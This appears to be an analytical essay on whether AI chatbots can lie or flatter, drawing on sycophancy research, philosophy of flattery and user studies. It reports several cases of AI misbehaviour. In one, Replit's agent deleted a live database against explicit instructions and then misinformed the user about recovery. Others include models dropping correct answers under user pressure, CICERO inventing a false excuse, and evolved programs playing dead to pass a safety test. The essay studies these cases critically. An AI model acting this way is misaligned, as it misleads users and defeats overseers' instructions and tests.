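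Experts gave the highest rating to switching from a correct to an incorrect position after the user objects, as happened in the Canberra case. Unwarranted praise for the user scored 1.74, but a deferential way of speaking scored only 0.21. So most experts would consider a model sycophantic if it called the author of the business plan a genius, but they would be much less sure if it merely treated the author with great respect.

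A statistical model of the ratings shows the same difference. Ye and colleagues scored each behaviour on how far it concerned the user's position rather than the user as a person (*P*) and on how openly the model expressed it (*E*), both in standard deviations from the average. They estimated

rating = 0.905 + 0.260*P* + 0.235*E* − 0.270*PE*

For behaviour one standard deviation towards the personal end (*P* = −1), each further standard deviation of openness adds about half a point (0.235 + 0.270). At the other end (*P* = 1), openness makes almost no difference. With only 24 kinds of behaviour, the exact numbers could easily change with different examples.

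Although 94.3% of the experts agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem, they disagreed considerably about what it includes. Differences between the kinds of behaviour accounted for only about 18% of the variation in individual ratings. The average ratings were very reliable (0.96 out of 1), but averaging the ratings of 106 people would be expected to give high reliability even if they agreed only slightly. Some of the disagreement may come from the scale, because five participants later said they had been unsure what its negative end meant. Ye and colleagues checked that their main findings didn't depend on these five.

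How sycophancy is defined can change how models rank. SycEval tests whether models give in when users dispute a fact, and it ranked Google's Gemini as the most sycophantic model it covered. ELEPHANT tests for behaviors such as emotional validation and acceptance of the user's framing when people ask for advice, and it ranked Gemini as the least sycophantic. Both results could be correct, which is less surprising given Vennemeyer and colleagues' finding that agreement and praise can vary separately inside a model.

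The survey can't show whether sycophancy requires a motive. Its items describe outputs, and Ye and colleagues deliberately avoid assuming an intention, since researchers usually can't observe one. The experts may have been rating how closely each output resembles what a sycophant would say.

### Definitions without a motive

When researchers define sycophancy without reference to motive, they need another way to distinguish it from justified agreement. Some studies make little attempt to do so. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) mentions unwarranted agreement as the broad definition, but its experiments use a chatbot that actively affirms users' views and reasoning, whether or not the users are right. That is reasonable for studying the effects of affirmation, but by the same standard a good teacher who affirms a pupil's correct answer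 would be sycophantic.

Atwell and colleagues (2025) judge sycophancy against Bayes' rule. As Ye and colleagues describe it, a model is sycophantic to the extent that it moves towards the user's position more than a rational agent would on the same evidence. In the earlier example with invented numbers, a model could reasonably lower its confidence in "Canberra" from 0.9 to 0.69, and any further drop would be sycophancy. This definition can also cover opinions and uncertain questions, but people may disagree about what the rational response is.

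*When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) proposes three conditions that a reply must meet to be sycophantic. The user must give a cue by expressing or implying a belief, a preference, an assumption or a view of themselves. The reply must shift towards that cue. The shift must also make the reply a worse guide to the truth, for example because the model drops a correct answer, overstates its confidence or leaves out a relevant alternative. Politeness and sympathy aren't sycophantic by themselves, and neither is changing an answer in response to good evidence.

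The reply about Sydney meets all three conditions. The user insisted, the model moved towards what the user said, and it gave up a correct answer for no good reason. We can conclude this without deciding whether the model was lying, which is the main advantage of leaving motives out of the conditions.

The business plan is a harder case because the user may not have given a cue. "I've worked on this for two years and I think it's going to change the industry" is clearly a cue, but "Please assess the attached plan" isn't. If the model responds to the second request by calling the plan brilliant, the praise isn't sycophantic under this rule, however excessive it is. Li and colleagues allow implicit cues, so they could say that anyone who submits their own work implies some hope for it. But then almost every request would contain a cue, and the condition would exclude very little. Much of what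 annoyed people about the GPT-4o update was uninvited praise, so a rule that requires a cue seems better suited to agreement than to praise.

The grandmother who sincerely thinks her grandson's feeble plan is brilliant raises a different problem. If he tells her he is proud of it and she agrees, her answer is sycophantic by the three conditions, though hardly anyone would call her a sycophant. *Alignment Without Understanding* (2025) argues that definitions based on agreement reduce sycophancy to surface behaviour. It proposes distinguishing three types of sycophancy and considering how they develop over a conversation. This captures more of the behaviour, but it wouldn't separate the grandmother from a flatterer either, because the difference lies in why she praised the plan.

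### Must a flatterer be insincere?

In *Flattery* (2008), the philosophers Yuval Eylon and David Heyd think that praise counts as flattery because of the speaker's motive. On their account, a flatterer need not say anything false, or anything he disbelieves. Suppose a student truthfully tells his professor that her latest book is excellent because he wants a better mark. He is flattering her, since he would have said the same about a bad book if that had been useful. But someone who gives false praise only to be polite or tactful isn't flattering.

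They describe two types of flatterer. The manipulative flatterer, like the student, coolly uses praise to get a particular benefit. The obsequious flatterer wants attention and friendship from someone above him, and may half believe what he says. He isn't deliberately deceiving anyone, because he doesn't fully understand his own motives. The distinction goes back to Aristotle, who used "flatterer" only for people who seek their own advantage, and "obsequious" for people who are too eager to please but have no such aim.

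So flattery doesn't require a belief that contradicts the praise, and we don't need to find out what a chatbot really thinks of the business plan to decide whether it flatters. But Eylon and Heyd still regard flattery as disingenuous, because the flatterer presents his words as an honest compliment when he has another reason for saying them. Even the obsequious flatterer, who doesn't see his own reasons clearly, wants the other person's regard. If a model wants nothing, it has no hidden reason for its praise and can't be a flatterer of either type.

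Part of their account applies to a system without motives. They compare flattery with counterfeit money, because a flatterer's compliment doesn't pass on knowledge, even when it is true. Suppose a model calls 95% of good plans brilliant, and also 90% of weak ones. If half of all plans are good, a plan it calls brilliant has about a 51% chance of being good, so the person who wrote it learns almost nothing from the praise. This is true even if the model has no desires. Someone whose excellent plan deserved the praise can also complain about this, and a definition that covers only *excessive* praise would miss that complaint.

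Eylon and Heyd's criticism of the flatterer's character doesn't carry over to models. They find flatterers contemptible for giving up their self-respect to win a favour or a friend. A model that has no self-respect can't give it up, so the contempt that "sycophant" usually conveys has no target, at least if the model is the only candidate.

### Could the gain be the developer's?

The developer may also be the one flattering users. A clothes shop might install mirrors that make customers look slimmer to sell more clothes. English speakers would call the mirrors flattering without thinking that mirrors want anything, and if anyone is flattering the customers for gain, it is the shop.

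A company that runs a chatbot also resembles the traditional flatterer because it depends on the people it pleases. Eylon and Heyd say that flattery normally comes from someone who is in an inferior position or in need, which is why rulers can compliment their subjects but usually can't flatter them. It's hard to say what a model needs from a user who wrote a business plan, but the company needs that user to keep using its product and perhaps to pay for it.

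Whether OpenAI is a flatterer depends on what its staff were trying to do. Germani and Spitale distinguish developers who deliberately exploit a model's tendency to agree from well-meaning ones who produce it by accident. OpenAI seems nearer the second group, since it says it didn't intend the behaviour and it withdrew the update quickly. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported the company's admission that it had given too much weight to immediate approval and too little to what users would want in the longer term. But the company chose to reward replies that users liked, and it launched the update because it gave testers' doubts less weight than users' approval. The owner of the shop might similarly say that he never asked for slimming mirrors and only kept whichever ones sold the most clothes. He would be less of a flatterer than someone who had ordered them on purpose, but once he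 knew why they worked, keeping them would be hard to excuse. Now that the cause of sycophancy is well known, developers who keep training models this way are also hard to excuse.

This still differs from ordinary flattery, which one person usually addresses to another they know something about. Nobody at OpenAI had read the plans that GPT-4o praised. Eylon and Heyd discuss a similar case in the work of Bernard Mandeville, an eighteenth-century writer who thought that lawgivers had invented morality by flattering the whole human race, and that people suspect flattery less when it is addressed to a wider audience. Eylon and Heyd think this stretches the concept so far that it loses its core. A chatbot's praise combines individual and mass flattery, because the policy covers hundreds of millions of people while each reply is about one person's plan. The company can be responsible for the policy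 without having had any opinion of that plan.

### Does a technical sense solve the problem?

Researchers are free to define "sycophancy" as agreement or praise beyond what is warranted, just as statisticians use "significant" to mean something other than important. If everyone in the conversation knows the definition, calling the reply about Sydney sycophantic doesn't attribute a motive to the model. But people outside statistics often take "significant" to mean important, and "sycophancy", which is also an insult in ordinary use, is easy to misread in a similar way.

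Even specialists don't keep to the technical sense. Ye and colleagues compare two developers' documents on how their models should behave, and find that OpenAI mainly treats sycophancy as a failure to provide accurate information, whereas Anthropic treats it more like a fault of character in someone the user trusts. A California bill defines "excessively sycophantic" behaviour by its likely effect on users' autonomy and choices. A company could therefore truthfully report that it had reduced sycophancy in OpenAI's sense without addressing the concerns of Anthropic or the legislators.

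The proposed replacements have the same problem. "Complacency" and "agreeableness bias" would also need definitions, and neither covers praise well. It seems better to keep the familiar word for replies and specify the behaviour, as in "sycophantic agreement" and "sycophantic praise". Calling the model itself a *sycophant* also attributes a motive to it, which can't be established by measuring how often it agrees or praises.

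## What do users notice, and what does it do to them?

Researchers can define sycophancy without mentioning a motive, but users describe their experience in ordinary words when they complain that a chatbot lied to them or flattered them. Psychologists, economists and computer scientists have studied when people apply such words to machines and how agreeable chatbots affect their users.

### Would people say that a robot lied?

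In *Can a Robot Lie?*, Kneer (2021) reports a preregistered experiment in which 333 people read a story about Ken, the receptionist at a London hotel. A guest asks to speak to the manager. Ken thinks the manager is in her office and doesn't want to be disturbed, so he says she isn't in the hotel. Some participants read that Ken was an experienced employee, and others that he was an advanced robot driven by artificial intelligence.

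When the manager was in her office, 92% said that Ken had lied, whether he was a human or a robot. In another version she had slipped out without Ken's knowledge, so his statement was accidentally true, as in Sartre's story about the prisoner. In that version, 75% said that the human had lied and 64% that the robot had, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.125). In every version, roughly three quarters or more thought that Ken had intended to deceive the guest, though when his statement was accidentally true they were more likely to say this of the human. They blamed the robot about as much as the human.

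Participants used the word "lie" much as philosophers do. When Ken's statement was true, fewer than 20% thought he had actually deceived the guest, yet most still said he had lied.

However, the story says that Ken *thinks* the manager is in her office, so participants didn't have to decide whether a robot can have beliefs, which is the hardest question about chatbots. Nobody can tell the user in the Canberra case what the model thought. Kneer also asked yes-or-no questions, and someone who thought the robot had lied only in a manner of speaking might well have answered "yes". He cites earlier work in which most people chose not to put a machine's "knowledge" in scare quotes when they had the option, but also a study in which people accepted a machine's painting as art and still denied that the machine had wanted to paint it.

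Kneer called for replications in other settings. A replication with chatbots would be particularly useful, because his experiment predates ChatGPT and many people have now used chatbots for years. It could also omit any description of what the machine thinks, to test whether people still say that it lied.

People may object more to a machine that conceals what it can do than to one that lies. Neuroscience News' *Robot Deception* describes an experiment in which 498 people each read about a robot that lied, a robot that concealed something it could do, or a robot that seemed to have an ability or inner state it lacked. They judged the concealment the most deceptive and approved of it least.

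### When a user says "it lied"

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit's AI coding agent. He had told it to make no more changes, but it deleted a live database. It then told him that he couldn't recover the data by rolling back to an earlier version, but this worked when he tried it. Lemkin complained publicly that the agent had lied to him.

The agent ran a command that destroyed data, against Lemkin's instructions, and then made a false statement about how to get the data back. To call this a lie is to claim that the agent knew the statement was false, but an agent that was simply mistaken about Replit's backup system would have written the same thing. When Lemkin questioned it, the agent also wrote that it had panicked. This may not be a real confession, because models often misdescribe why they did something, and a programmer in a story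 would probably say the same after deleting a database. Lemkin was plainly right that the agent had misinformed him about something important, but it is harder to say whether it had lied, and he could not check.

In *Banal Deception & Human-AI Ecosystems*, Zhan, Xu and colleagues (2024) surveyed 220 ChatGPT users in Britain and the United States who said they had received deceptive answers. The most common kinds, neither much like a lie, were oversimplified answers, reported by 54%, and outdated ones, reported by 42%. Zhan and colleagues call such cases "banal" deception, a term from the media scholar Simone Natale, because they arise from how people interpret a machine's output and don't require the machine to have a goal. The survey included only people who reported deceptive answers, so it can't show how common the experience is.

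It does show whom such users hold responsible. Half chose ChatGPT's designers, 21% chose ChatGPT itself and 10% chose the users. This looks different from Kneer's finding that people blame a robot as much as a human, but he asked only how much blame Ken deserved. If he had also asked about the company that built the robot, many participants might have shifted some of the blame to the company.

Few of Zhan and colleagues' participants treated ChatGPT as they might treat a person who had lied to them. After a deceptive answer, 54% said they kept using it, 39% used it less and 7% stopped. About 9% said they always checked its answers. These figures come from people's recollections in a survey that took about four minutes, so they are a rough guide to what people did.

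### Can people recognise flattery?

Rehani and colleagues developed their questionnaire, the Social Sycophancy Scale, from 30 statements covering nine possible aspects of sycophancy. They recruited three samples of 291, 291 and 295 people. Each participant read one conversation between a chatbot and someone else, then rated the statements about the chatbot from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The researchers used factor analysis, a method for finding groups of statements that people tend to rate alike, and ended up with eight statements in three groups, or factors.

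| Factor | What the statements say about the chatbot |
|---|---|
| Uncritical agreement | It supported the user's viewpoint, didn't disagree with the user's points and didn't question the user's assumptions |
| Obsequiousness | It flattered the user excessively, seemed eager to please and made a priority of getting into the user's good graces |
| Excitement | It was enthusiastic about the conversation and seemed excited to engage with the user |

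In the second and third samples, some participants read conversations with chatbots instructed to agree and flatter, and others read conversations with chatbots instructed to challenge the user. The flattering chatbots scored higher overall and on each factor. So people who read someone else's conversation can tell the two apart, at least when the difference is this large.

The scale doesn't require a right answer, so it suits business plans and personal problems, but it also can't distinguish warranted agreement from unwarranted agreement. A chatbot that agreed that Australia's capital is Canberra could score as high for uncritical agreement as one that agreed it was Sydney. Enthusiasm also raises the score, although participants tended to think well of chatbots that seemed excited and badly of those that seemed obsequious. Chatbots that scored higher for sycophancy also tended to seem more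 empathetic, so a developer who tried to lower the score might make a chatbot colder.

None of the eight statements is about sincerity, although dictionary definitions include it. The researchers dropped the statements about sincerity after the first study for statistical reasons. The ratings were inconsistent, and some analyses gave impossible results, in which the statistical model appeared to explain more than 100% of the variation in a statement's ratings. These are good reasons to leave a statement out of a questionnaire, but they don't show that sincerity is irrelevant to sycophancy. Participants may have disagreed about whether a chatbot can be sincere. The conversations in the first study also came from research on empathy, so none of the chatbots had instructions to flatter anyone.

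A chatbot is harder to judge when it is talking about your own life. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their past with a chatbot that either took their side or told them they had been wrong. Some of the people whose chatbot took their side later called it "objective", "fair" or free from bias, and the researchers found no difference between the two groups in how often people did so.

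Participants may still have noticed that the chatbot agreed with them. They were writing down their general impressions, and nobody had asked them whether it was biased. And if you already think you were in the right, a chatbot that says so will seem to have judged the matter well, so you can notice that it agrees with you without suspecting flattery.

A user also sees only one reply, so someone who submits a business plan doesn't know what the chatbot would have said if a rival had written it. Researchers can compare replies to the same work. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) varied how the user introduced poems, arguments and mathematical work to an ordinary version of OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, then compared the feedback. Adding "I really like" made the feedback more positive in 94.7% of the comparisons that weren't ties, and adding "I wrote" did so in 79.5%.

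### Being told that you are right

Chatbots side with users more often than people do. Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models on requests for personal advice and found that the models endorsed the user's actions about 50% more often than human advisers did. They also tested models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had decided against all of these posters, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases on average. The Decoder gives the example of someone who had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The most popular human reply was that visitors are supposed to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable".

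Cheng and colleagues then ran two preregistered experiments to test how this affects people. In the first, 804 people imagined being the poster in one of four such conflicts and read a reply that either supported or criticised them. The second was the live chat, in which participants discussed a conflict of their own for eight rounds. The table shows how much higher or lower average ratings were with the supportive chatbot than with the critical one.

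| What participants rated | Written scenario | Live chat |
|---|---|---|
| How right their own behaviour was | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −10% |
| Quality of the replies | +9% | +9% |
| Trust in the chatbot's competence | +6% | +8% |
| Trust in the chatbot's morals | +6% | +9% |
| Likelihood of using it again for similar questions | +13% | +13% |

In the live chat, people whose chatbot took their side rated their own behaviour about one point more right on a seven-point scale, and were about half a point less willing to apologise, make amends or change something about themselves. The effects didn't vary detectably with people's age, personality or attitude to AI. One possible reason for the effects is that the supportive chatbot mentioned the other person's point of view in fewer than 10% of its replies. Cheng and colleagues published an expanded version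 in *Science* in 2026, with three experiments and 2,405 participants, and again found that a single conversation made people less willing to take responsibility and repair the relationship.

The main weakness of the live experiment is that it compared the supportive chatbot with a critical one rather than a neutral one. The critical chatbot was instructed to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", so criticism could explain some or all of the difference between the groups. We also don't know who was at fault in these conflicts. The supportive chatbot told everyone that they were right, and some of them probably were, so they may have had nothing to apologise for. The written scenarios are better evidence of harm in this respect, since the forum had already judged the poster to be in the wrong, but participants only imagined being the poster.

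Comparing sycophantic chatbots with neutral ones gives a weaker result. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* describes experiments that included a neutral chatbot, instructed to present several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing. Over three weeks, people who used a sycophantic chatbot felt more certain of their views than people whose chatbot challenged them, but not detectably more than people who used the neutral one. In a separate experiment on conflicts, with 1,099 participants, those who had one conversation with a sycophantic chatbot didn't blame the other person more than those who had a neutral conversation, and weren't worse at seeing that person's side.

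A chatbot's verdict on a quarrel can influence how people see it, and the effect depends a good deal on whether the verdict favors them. It is less clear that a flattering chatbot leaves people more self-righteous than an even-handed one would.

### Flattery and decisions

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people ten decisions each from a set of 30, which included investing money, forecasting the stock market and choosing how much money to share with someone else. Participants first said which way they were leaning. Then they either talked to an ordinary chatbot, talked to one instructed to be more sycophantic, or went straight to their final decision without talking to a chatbot.

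The ordinary chatbot did favour what people already wanted to do. It was 29 percentage points more likely to mention an argument if the argument supported the user's leaning. To test whether this pushed people further in that direction, Conlon and Schwardmann measured the gap between the final choices of people who had started out leaning in opposite directions.

Suppose that, without a chatbot, people who lean towards generosity share $6 on average and people who lean the other way share $1, a gap of $5. Across the 30 decisions, the ordinary chatbot reduced such gaps by 0.22 standard deviations on average. If it had only encouraged everyone's first thoughts, the gaps would have grown, and 82% of the 249 experts who predicted the result had expected them to grow.

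A smaller gap can mean worse decisions, because a chatbot can talk someone out of a good one. But on the decisions that had a correct answer, people who used the ordinary chatbot were slightly more accurate than people who used none, by 0.12 standard deviations. Conlon and Schwardmann think the chatbot's flattery mattered less than the useful information that came with it. The results for the more sycophantic chatbot fit this explanation. It reduced the gap less than the ordinary one did, and left people about as far apart as those who had used no chatbot.

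More flattery kept people closer to their original position in both Conlon and Schwardmann's study and that of Cheng and colleagues, although the findings seem to contradict each other. A chatbot can give you new information about the stock market, but its only information about your quarrel comes from you. That could explain why flattery had more influence over the quarrels. Another difference is that Conlon and Schwardmann measured real decisions, while Cheng and colleagues measured what people said they were willing to do.

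Findings on political opinions are also mixed. Conlon and Schwardmann report that Rathje and colleagues (2025) found that ordinary models did not change people's attitudes to four divisive issues, but models explicitly told to agree or disagree sometimes did.

### What people like and what helps them

Naveed and Fain compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. They told one to put accuracy before agreement while remaining respectful, one to be mildly sycophantic and one to be strongly sycophantic, and they gave the fourth no special instructions. They first tested each version on factual questions with a simulated user who kept arguing for a wrong answer, much as the user in the Canberra case did. By the end, the accurate version was right 81.9% of the time, the ordinary one 59.6%, the mildly sycophantic one 44.7% and the strongly sycophantic one 8.7%.

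Then 200 people each talked with one of the four versions about three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should be standard. They liked the accurate version least, a result Naveed and Fain call the accuracy-approval gap. On five-point scales, the accurate version scored 3.66 for respect, compared with 4.47 for the strongly sycophantic version. It scored 3.76 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, while the ordinary version scored 4.41 and 4.26.

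Participants discussed matters of opinion and never saw the factual test in which the other versions gave way, so their ratings don't show that they preferred false answers. The instructions changed both the chatbot's tone and how readily it agreed, so people may have disliked the way the accurate version disagreed rather than the disagreement itself. But a developer who chose between the versions by these ratings would have rejected the most reliable one, which is how training on users' approval can reward agreement.

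The accurate version, which was less popular, had few measurable advantages for its users. Participants changed their opinions in about 37% of discussions, and this rate hardly varied between versions. They became less confident in 13.9% of discussions with the accurate version and 3.6% with the ordinary one, but the overall evidence for a difference between versions was borderline after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. In a second experiment, 198 people drafted two emails, such as a complaint about receiving the wrong headphones, and revised them after feedback. The emails improved by about 0.3 points on a 0-to-5 scale, and their final quality was similar whichever version gave the feedback.

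This is weak evidence that flattery does no harm to people's work. The emails were short and fairly easy, another language model marked them, and participants typically exchanged only about three messages with the chatbot on each. False praise for a business plan could do much more harm, because its author might act on it.

The studies disagree about whether people want more flattery than they get now. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, people preferred the flattering chatbot. In one experiment in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, 500 people tried a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot without knowing which was which, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. They tended to say that it understood them best, not that its advice was more useful. But Naveed and Fain's participants didn't rate the sycophantic versions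 higher than the ordinary one, and Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one.

The most likely explanation is that these researchers compared flattery with different things. People preferred a flattering chatbot to one that criticised them or gave them no encouragement, but not to an ordinary chatbot, which is already quite agreeable. Without special instructions, Naveed and Fain's model sided with the user's stated view 72% to 80% of the time on standard tests where an impartial model would score about 50%. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing models may already provide about as much validation as users want. If so, competition for users gives developers little reason to make chatbots either more or less flattering.

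### Three weeks of flattery

The experiments behind these effects on decisions, opinions and quarrels each lasted a single sitting, except the one that compared how sure people felt. That study was the longest, with 1,364 adults in the United States taking part for three weeks. People in three of the groups each had 12 conversations about personal matters with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, and a fourth group had no chatbot. The researchers chose topics on which flattery could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

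People with the sycophantic chatbot became less satisfied with their dealings with other people than those with the neutral one. Their average satisfaction was 5.51 out of 7, against 5.70 for the neutral group, which is a small difference. If you picked one person at random from each group, the one with the sycophantic chatbot would be less satisfied about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if flattery had no effect. The sycophantic chatbot's users didn't spend less time with other people.

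The sycophantic chatbot also came closer to matching friends and family in making people feel understood. People in the neutral group felt 0.56 points more understood by the people in their lives than by the chatbot. In the sycophantic group, the difference was only 0.13 points. That group felt more understood by the chatbot than the neutral group did, but not significantly less understood by other people. The researchers think that comparing other people with the chatbot made human company less satisfying. By the end, participants in the sycophantic group were nearly as inclined to ask the chatbot for personal advice as to ask someone close to them.

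A shorter experiment suggests how this might begin. After one conversation about a personal problem, people who had talked to a sycophantic chatbot expected to need more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand it. They were also more likely to feel they had already talked about it enough. Both effects were small.

The three-week results warrant caution. The researchers had named four main outcomes in advance and found an effect on only one, the inclination to ask the chatbot for advice. The sycophantic chatbot didn't significantly change how well people felt others understood them, how open they were to being wrong, or how favourably they compared themselves with others. Satisfaction with human company was an exploratory measure, so that finding needs replication. It is also unclear whether the effect would grow or fade over years of use.

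## Does users' experience settle whether the model lied or flattered?

Users often notice when a chatbot misinforms them, and researchers can measure some of flattery's effects on people. Someone might use these facts to defend any of three claims. The evidence claim is that feeling lied to is evidence of a lie. The usage claim is that a lie is whatever competent speakers call a lie. The effects claim is that only the effects on people matter, not what the model is or whether it lied. Each claim needs its own defence, though it's easy to switch between them without noticing when arguing about chatbots.

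### Is feeling lied to evidence of a lie?

Users can sometimes sense that something is wrong with a chatbot's answers before they can say what, much as people can sense that a friend is lying. Some expert testers thought OpenAI's flattering update felt slightly off, and they were right, while the company's automated tests missed the problem. The evidence claim requires only that such feelings carry some weight, even if they are sometimes mistaken.

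How much they count depends on how often people have the same feeling when nobody has lied. Suppose users feel lied to after 80% of the lies they discover and after 60% of the honest errors. Suppose also that one in five of the falsehoods they discover is a lie, so the odds of a lie are one to four. The feeling then multiplies those odds by 80/60:

odds of a lie = 1/4 × 80/60 = 1/3

With these invented numbers, the user's feeling raises the probability of a lie from 20% to 25%. The feeling is therefore evidence of a lie, but an honest error is still three times as likely.

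Honest errors might feel like lies to users. In the seahorse case, a user looks for an emoji that a model has confidently described and can't find it. She follows the model's link to a forum post by someone who misremembered. She would expect a con artist to back a confident claim with worthless evidence like this, even though the model was making something like an honest error.

People who are flattered often don't notice it. Someone who is told that their weak business plan is brilliant may feel they got good advice. Similarly, some participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiment described a chatbot as objective when it took their side. A user who doesn't feel flattered may therefore have received either a candid answer or successful flattery.

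Another problem is that a chatbot's user usually has only its words, while a friend's voice or face may also reveal something about what he believes. Imagine two models that produce the same conversation about Australia, but only one still believes the capital is Canberra. The user has the same experience with both. Once you have read the conversation, learning that the user felt lied to gives you no more evidence about the model. A person who has used a chatbot for months may judge it better than a newcomer, but only because she has read more of its replies.

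Asking the model doesn't help much either. *Chatbot apologies* (Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz, 2025) describes a conversation with Microsoft's Copilot that the user opened by complaining that an earlier answer had cost them $130. Copilot said it was "really sorry" and understood the frustration, then asked what the topic had been. In another conversation, Google's Gemini wrote a story about a male surgeon, and when the user asked why the surgeon was a man, it attributed the choice to its own "subconscious bias". Chatbots tend to apologise when someone expresses a grievance, whether or not it is justified. If the user in the Canberra case accuses the model of lying and it apologises, the apology could be another case of agreeing with the user.

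Users' complaints are a good reason to investigate. If thousands of people suddenly report that a chatbot praises everything they write, it probably does, and that may be enough to make it sycophantic in the sense AI researchers use. The complaints are much weaker evidence that the praise is insincere.

### Is a lie whatever people call a lie?

To find out what lying is, we have to pay attention to how people use the word, which chemists did not have to do to find out what gold is. Philosophers test their definitions against ordinary judgements, and a definition that excluded most of what people call lies would be a bad one. If nearly all competent speakers said that chatbots lie, a philosopher who insisted they were all wrong would seem to be talking about something other than lying. Kneer's experiment gives this argument some support, since most participants were willing to say that a robot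 had lied.

But users disagree. One reader of the Canberra conversation might say that the model lied, another that it got confused, and a third that it only predicts words. If a lie is whatever speakers call one, the model both lied and didn't lie. Going by the majority would avoid the contradiction, but then a small shift in opinion next year could turn today's reply from a lie into an error without any change in the reply itself.

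A defender of the usage claim could instead appeal to what fully informed speakers would say. That is more plausible, but those speakers would presumably want to know whether the model believed what it said. If they learned that it had sincerely changed its mind, most would withdraw the accusation. Their verdict would then depend on a fact about the model, which we would still have to find.

Describing how people use a word also doesn't show that it applies in a particular case. Jurors can know exactly what "murder" means and still convict an innocent man because they have bad information. Kneer told his participants what the robot thought, so their answers are evidence that "lie" can apply to a machine that says the opposite of what it thinks, but not that any existing machine thinks anything.

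Usage could change so that "lying" no longer requires a belief, at least for machines. People already say that a faulty fuel gauge lies. If "the model lied" came to mean only that it gave a false answer that could mislead someone, it would be true in the Canberra case. It would also be a weaker accusation, because nobody thinks a lying fuel gauge knew how much petrol was left. A user who wants to say that the model knew better would still need the older meaning.

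People can call a chatbot flattering, just as they can a mirror, without deciding whether it wants anything. Calling it flattering therefore doesn't show that it was trying to win their approval.

### What can we do without an answer?

The effects claim would make this dispute unnecessary. Park and colleagues come close to that claim in *AI Deception*, arguing that philosophical debates shouldn't delay research on deceptive AI or society's response to it. People can observe that a system regularly leaves its users with false beliefs, and foresee the harm, before anyone understands what it would mean for an AI system to have beliefs and goals.

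They support this by restating their concern in terms that sceptics accept. Someone who thinks that models only play roles should still worry that a model may unexpectedly adopt a deceptive one. Even if models only predict words, we can still ask whether those words tend to give people true or false beliefs. After CICERO, Meta's *Diplomacy*-playing program, was offline for ten minutes, another player asked where it had been, and it said it was on the phone with its girlfriend. That claim was false whatever theory of mind is correct, and it gave the other player a reason to trust CICERO.

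Researchers can count how often a model abandons a correct answer, and test what people believe before and after talking to it. A developer can then change the training and check whether these measurements improve. OpenAI rightly withdrew its flattering update to GPT-4o within days, without first settling whether the model had opinions about users' business plans.

The argument is only that the question shouldn't delay a response, and the question may still be worth answering. If a well is making people ill, the town should close it before anyone has identified the cause. But to decide whether boiling the water will make it safe, the town needs to know whether the cause is a germ or lead. Park and colleagues also see a use for the question about models. In the same appendix, they argue that beliefs and desires are powerful tools for predicting when a system will answer honestly.

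It is also unclear which effects matter. If only happiness, money and health count, a pleasant falsehood may be harmless. If a false belief also counts, the seahorse reply and a deliberate lie about emojis have the same effect on the user. That standard is acceptable for measuring how well informed users are, but it leaves out most of what people mean when they complain of a lie.

### Prediction and remedy

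Suppose two models have had identical effects on users so far, giving way equally often when users insisted and leaving them with the same number of false beliefs. One retains the right answer but agrees with users when that is likely to win approval. The other habitually agrees with whatever users insist on.

A model that seeks approval and one that agrees out of habit might behave differently in a new setting. Suppose a company asks each model to check a database of capital cities overnight, and a note in the file says that Australia's capital is Sydney. The approval-seeking model has nobody to please, so it will probably correct the note, while the habitual one might defer to the note as it does to an insistent user and leave it unchanged.

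The difference could also affect whether retraining works. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a developer penalises both models for giving way during training, until each does so in only 1% of test conversations. The model with a weakened habit may well continue to give way rarely with its users. But the model that tracks what wins approval might have learned that testers dislike agreement while customers still enjoy it, and give way to 20% of customers.

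Something like this has happened with much simpler systems. Park and colleagues describe digital organisms, small programs that copied themselves and evolved. Researchers tried to stop them from copying too quickly by using a safety test to eliminate the faster ones. Some evolved to play dead during the test, so it recorded slow copying, and they went on copying quickly afterwards. Anyone who judged the safeguard by its measured effects would have concluded that it worked.

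A defender of the effects claim could reply that the developer should keep measuring the model's effects once it is in use. That may be enough for small, frequent and reversible errors. If a chatbot gets a country's capital wrong, the developer can find the error in a sample of conversations and correct it. But measuring effects during use is a poor way to learn how an agent will behave the first time it can delete a company's database.

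The digital organisms also limit what this argument proves. Nobody supposes they believed they were taking a test, but to predict their behaviour you had to know that they responded to the test's conditions. Similarly, to predict what a model will say, a developer needs to know whether it still quasi-believes, in Chalmers's sense, that the capital is Canberra, and what makes it say otherwise. A record of effects isn't enough for this, but the developer doesn't have to decide whether the model has a mind.

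The right remedy depends on the same facts. If the model gives too much weight to what users say, the developer could train it on conversations in which users are sometimes right and sometimes wrong, so that it learns to tell good evidence from insistence. If the model hides the right answer to win approval, the developer needs to change what training rewards.

The cause of a false answer also affects how a user can correct it. If a model agreed about Sydney under pressure, asking again in a new conversation without mentioning Sydney will probably produce the right answer. That won't work for the seahorse emoji, because the model gives the false answer even without pressure, so the user has to check another source.

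Some of Park and colleagues' proposals depend on these distinctions. They recommend research on "AI lie detectors", which can't work unless the model contains something its statements can contradict. Laws that require companies to disclose when people are talking to a machine, which they also propose, don't depend on the distinctions, because a company can comply whatever the machine believes.

### Blame, apology and trust

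If a novelist's friends all praise her books but laugh at them in private, most people would say they have wronged her, even if she never finds out and is happier and better off for their praise. If a chatbot praises the same books, she may be just as badly informed about them. But whether anyone has wronged her in the same way depends on whether the chatbot, or someone behind it, thinks less of the books than the chatbot says.

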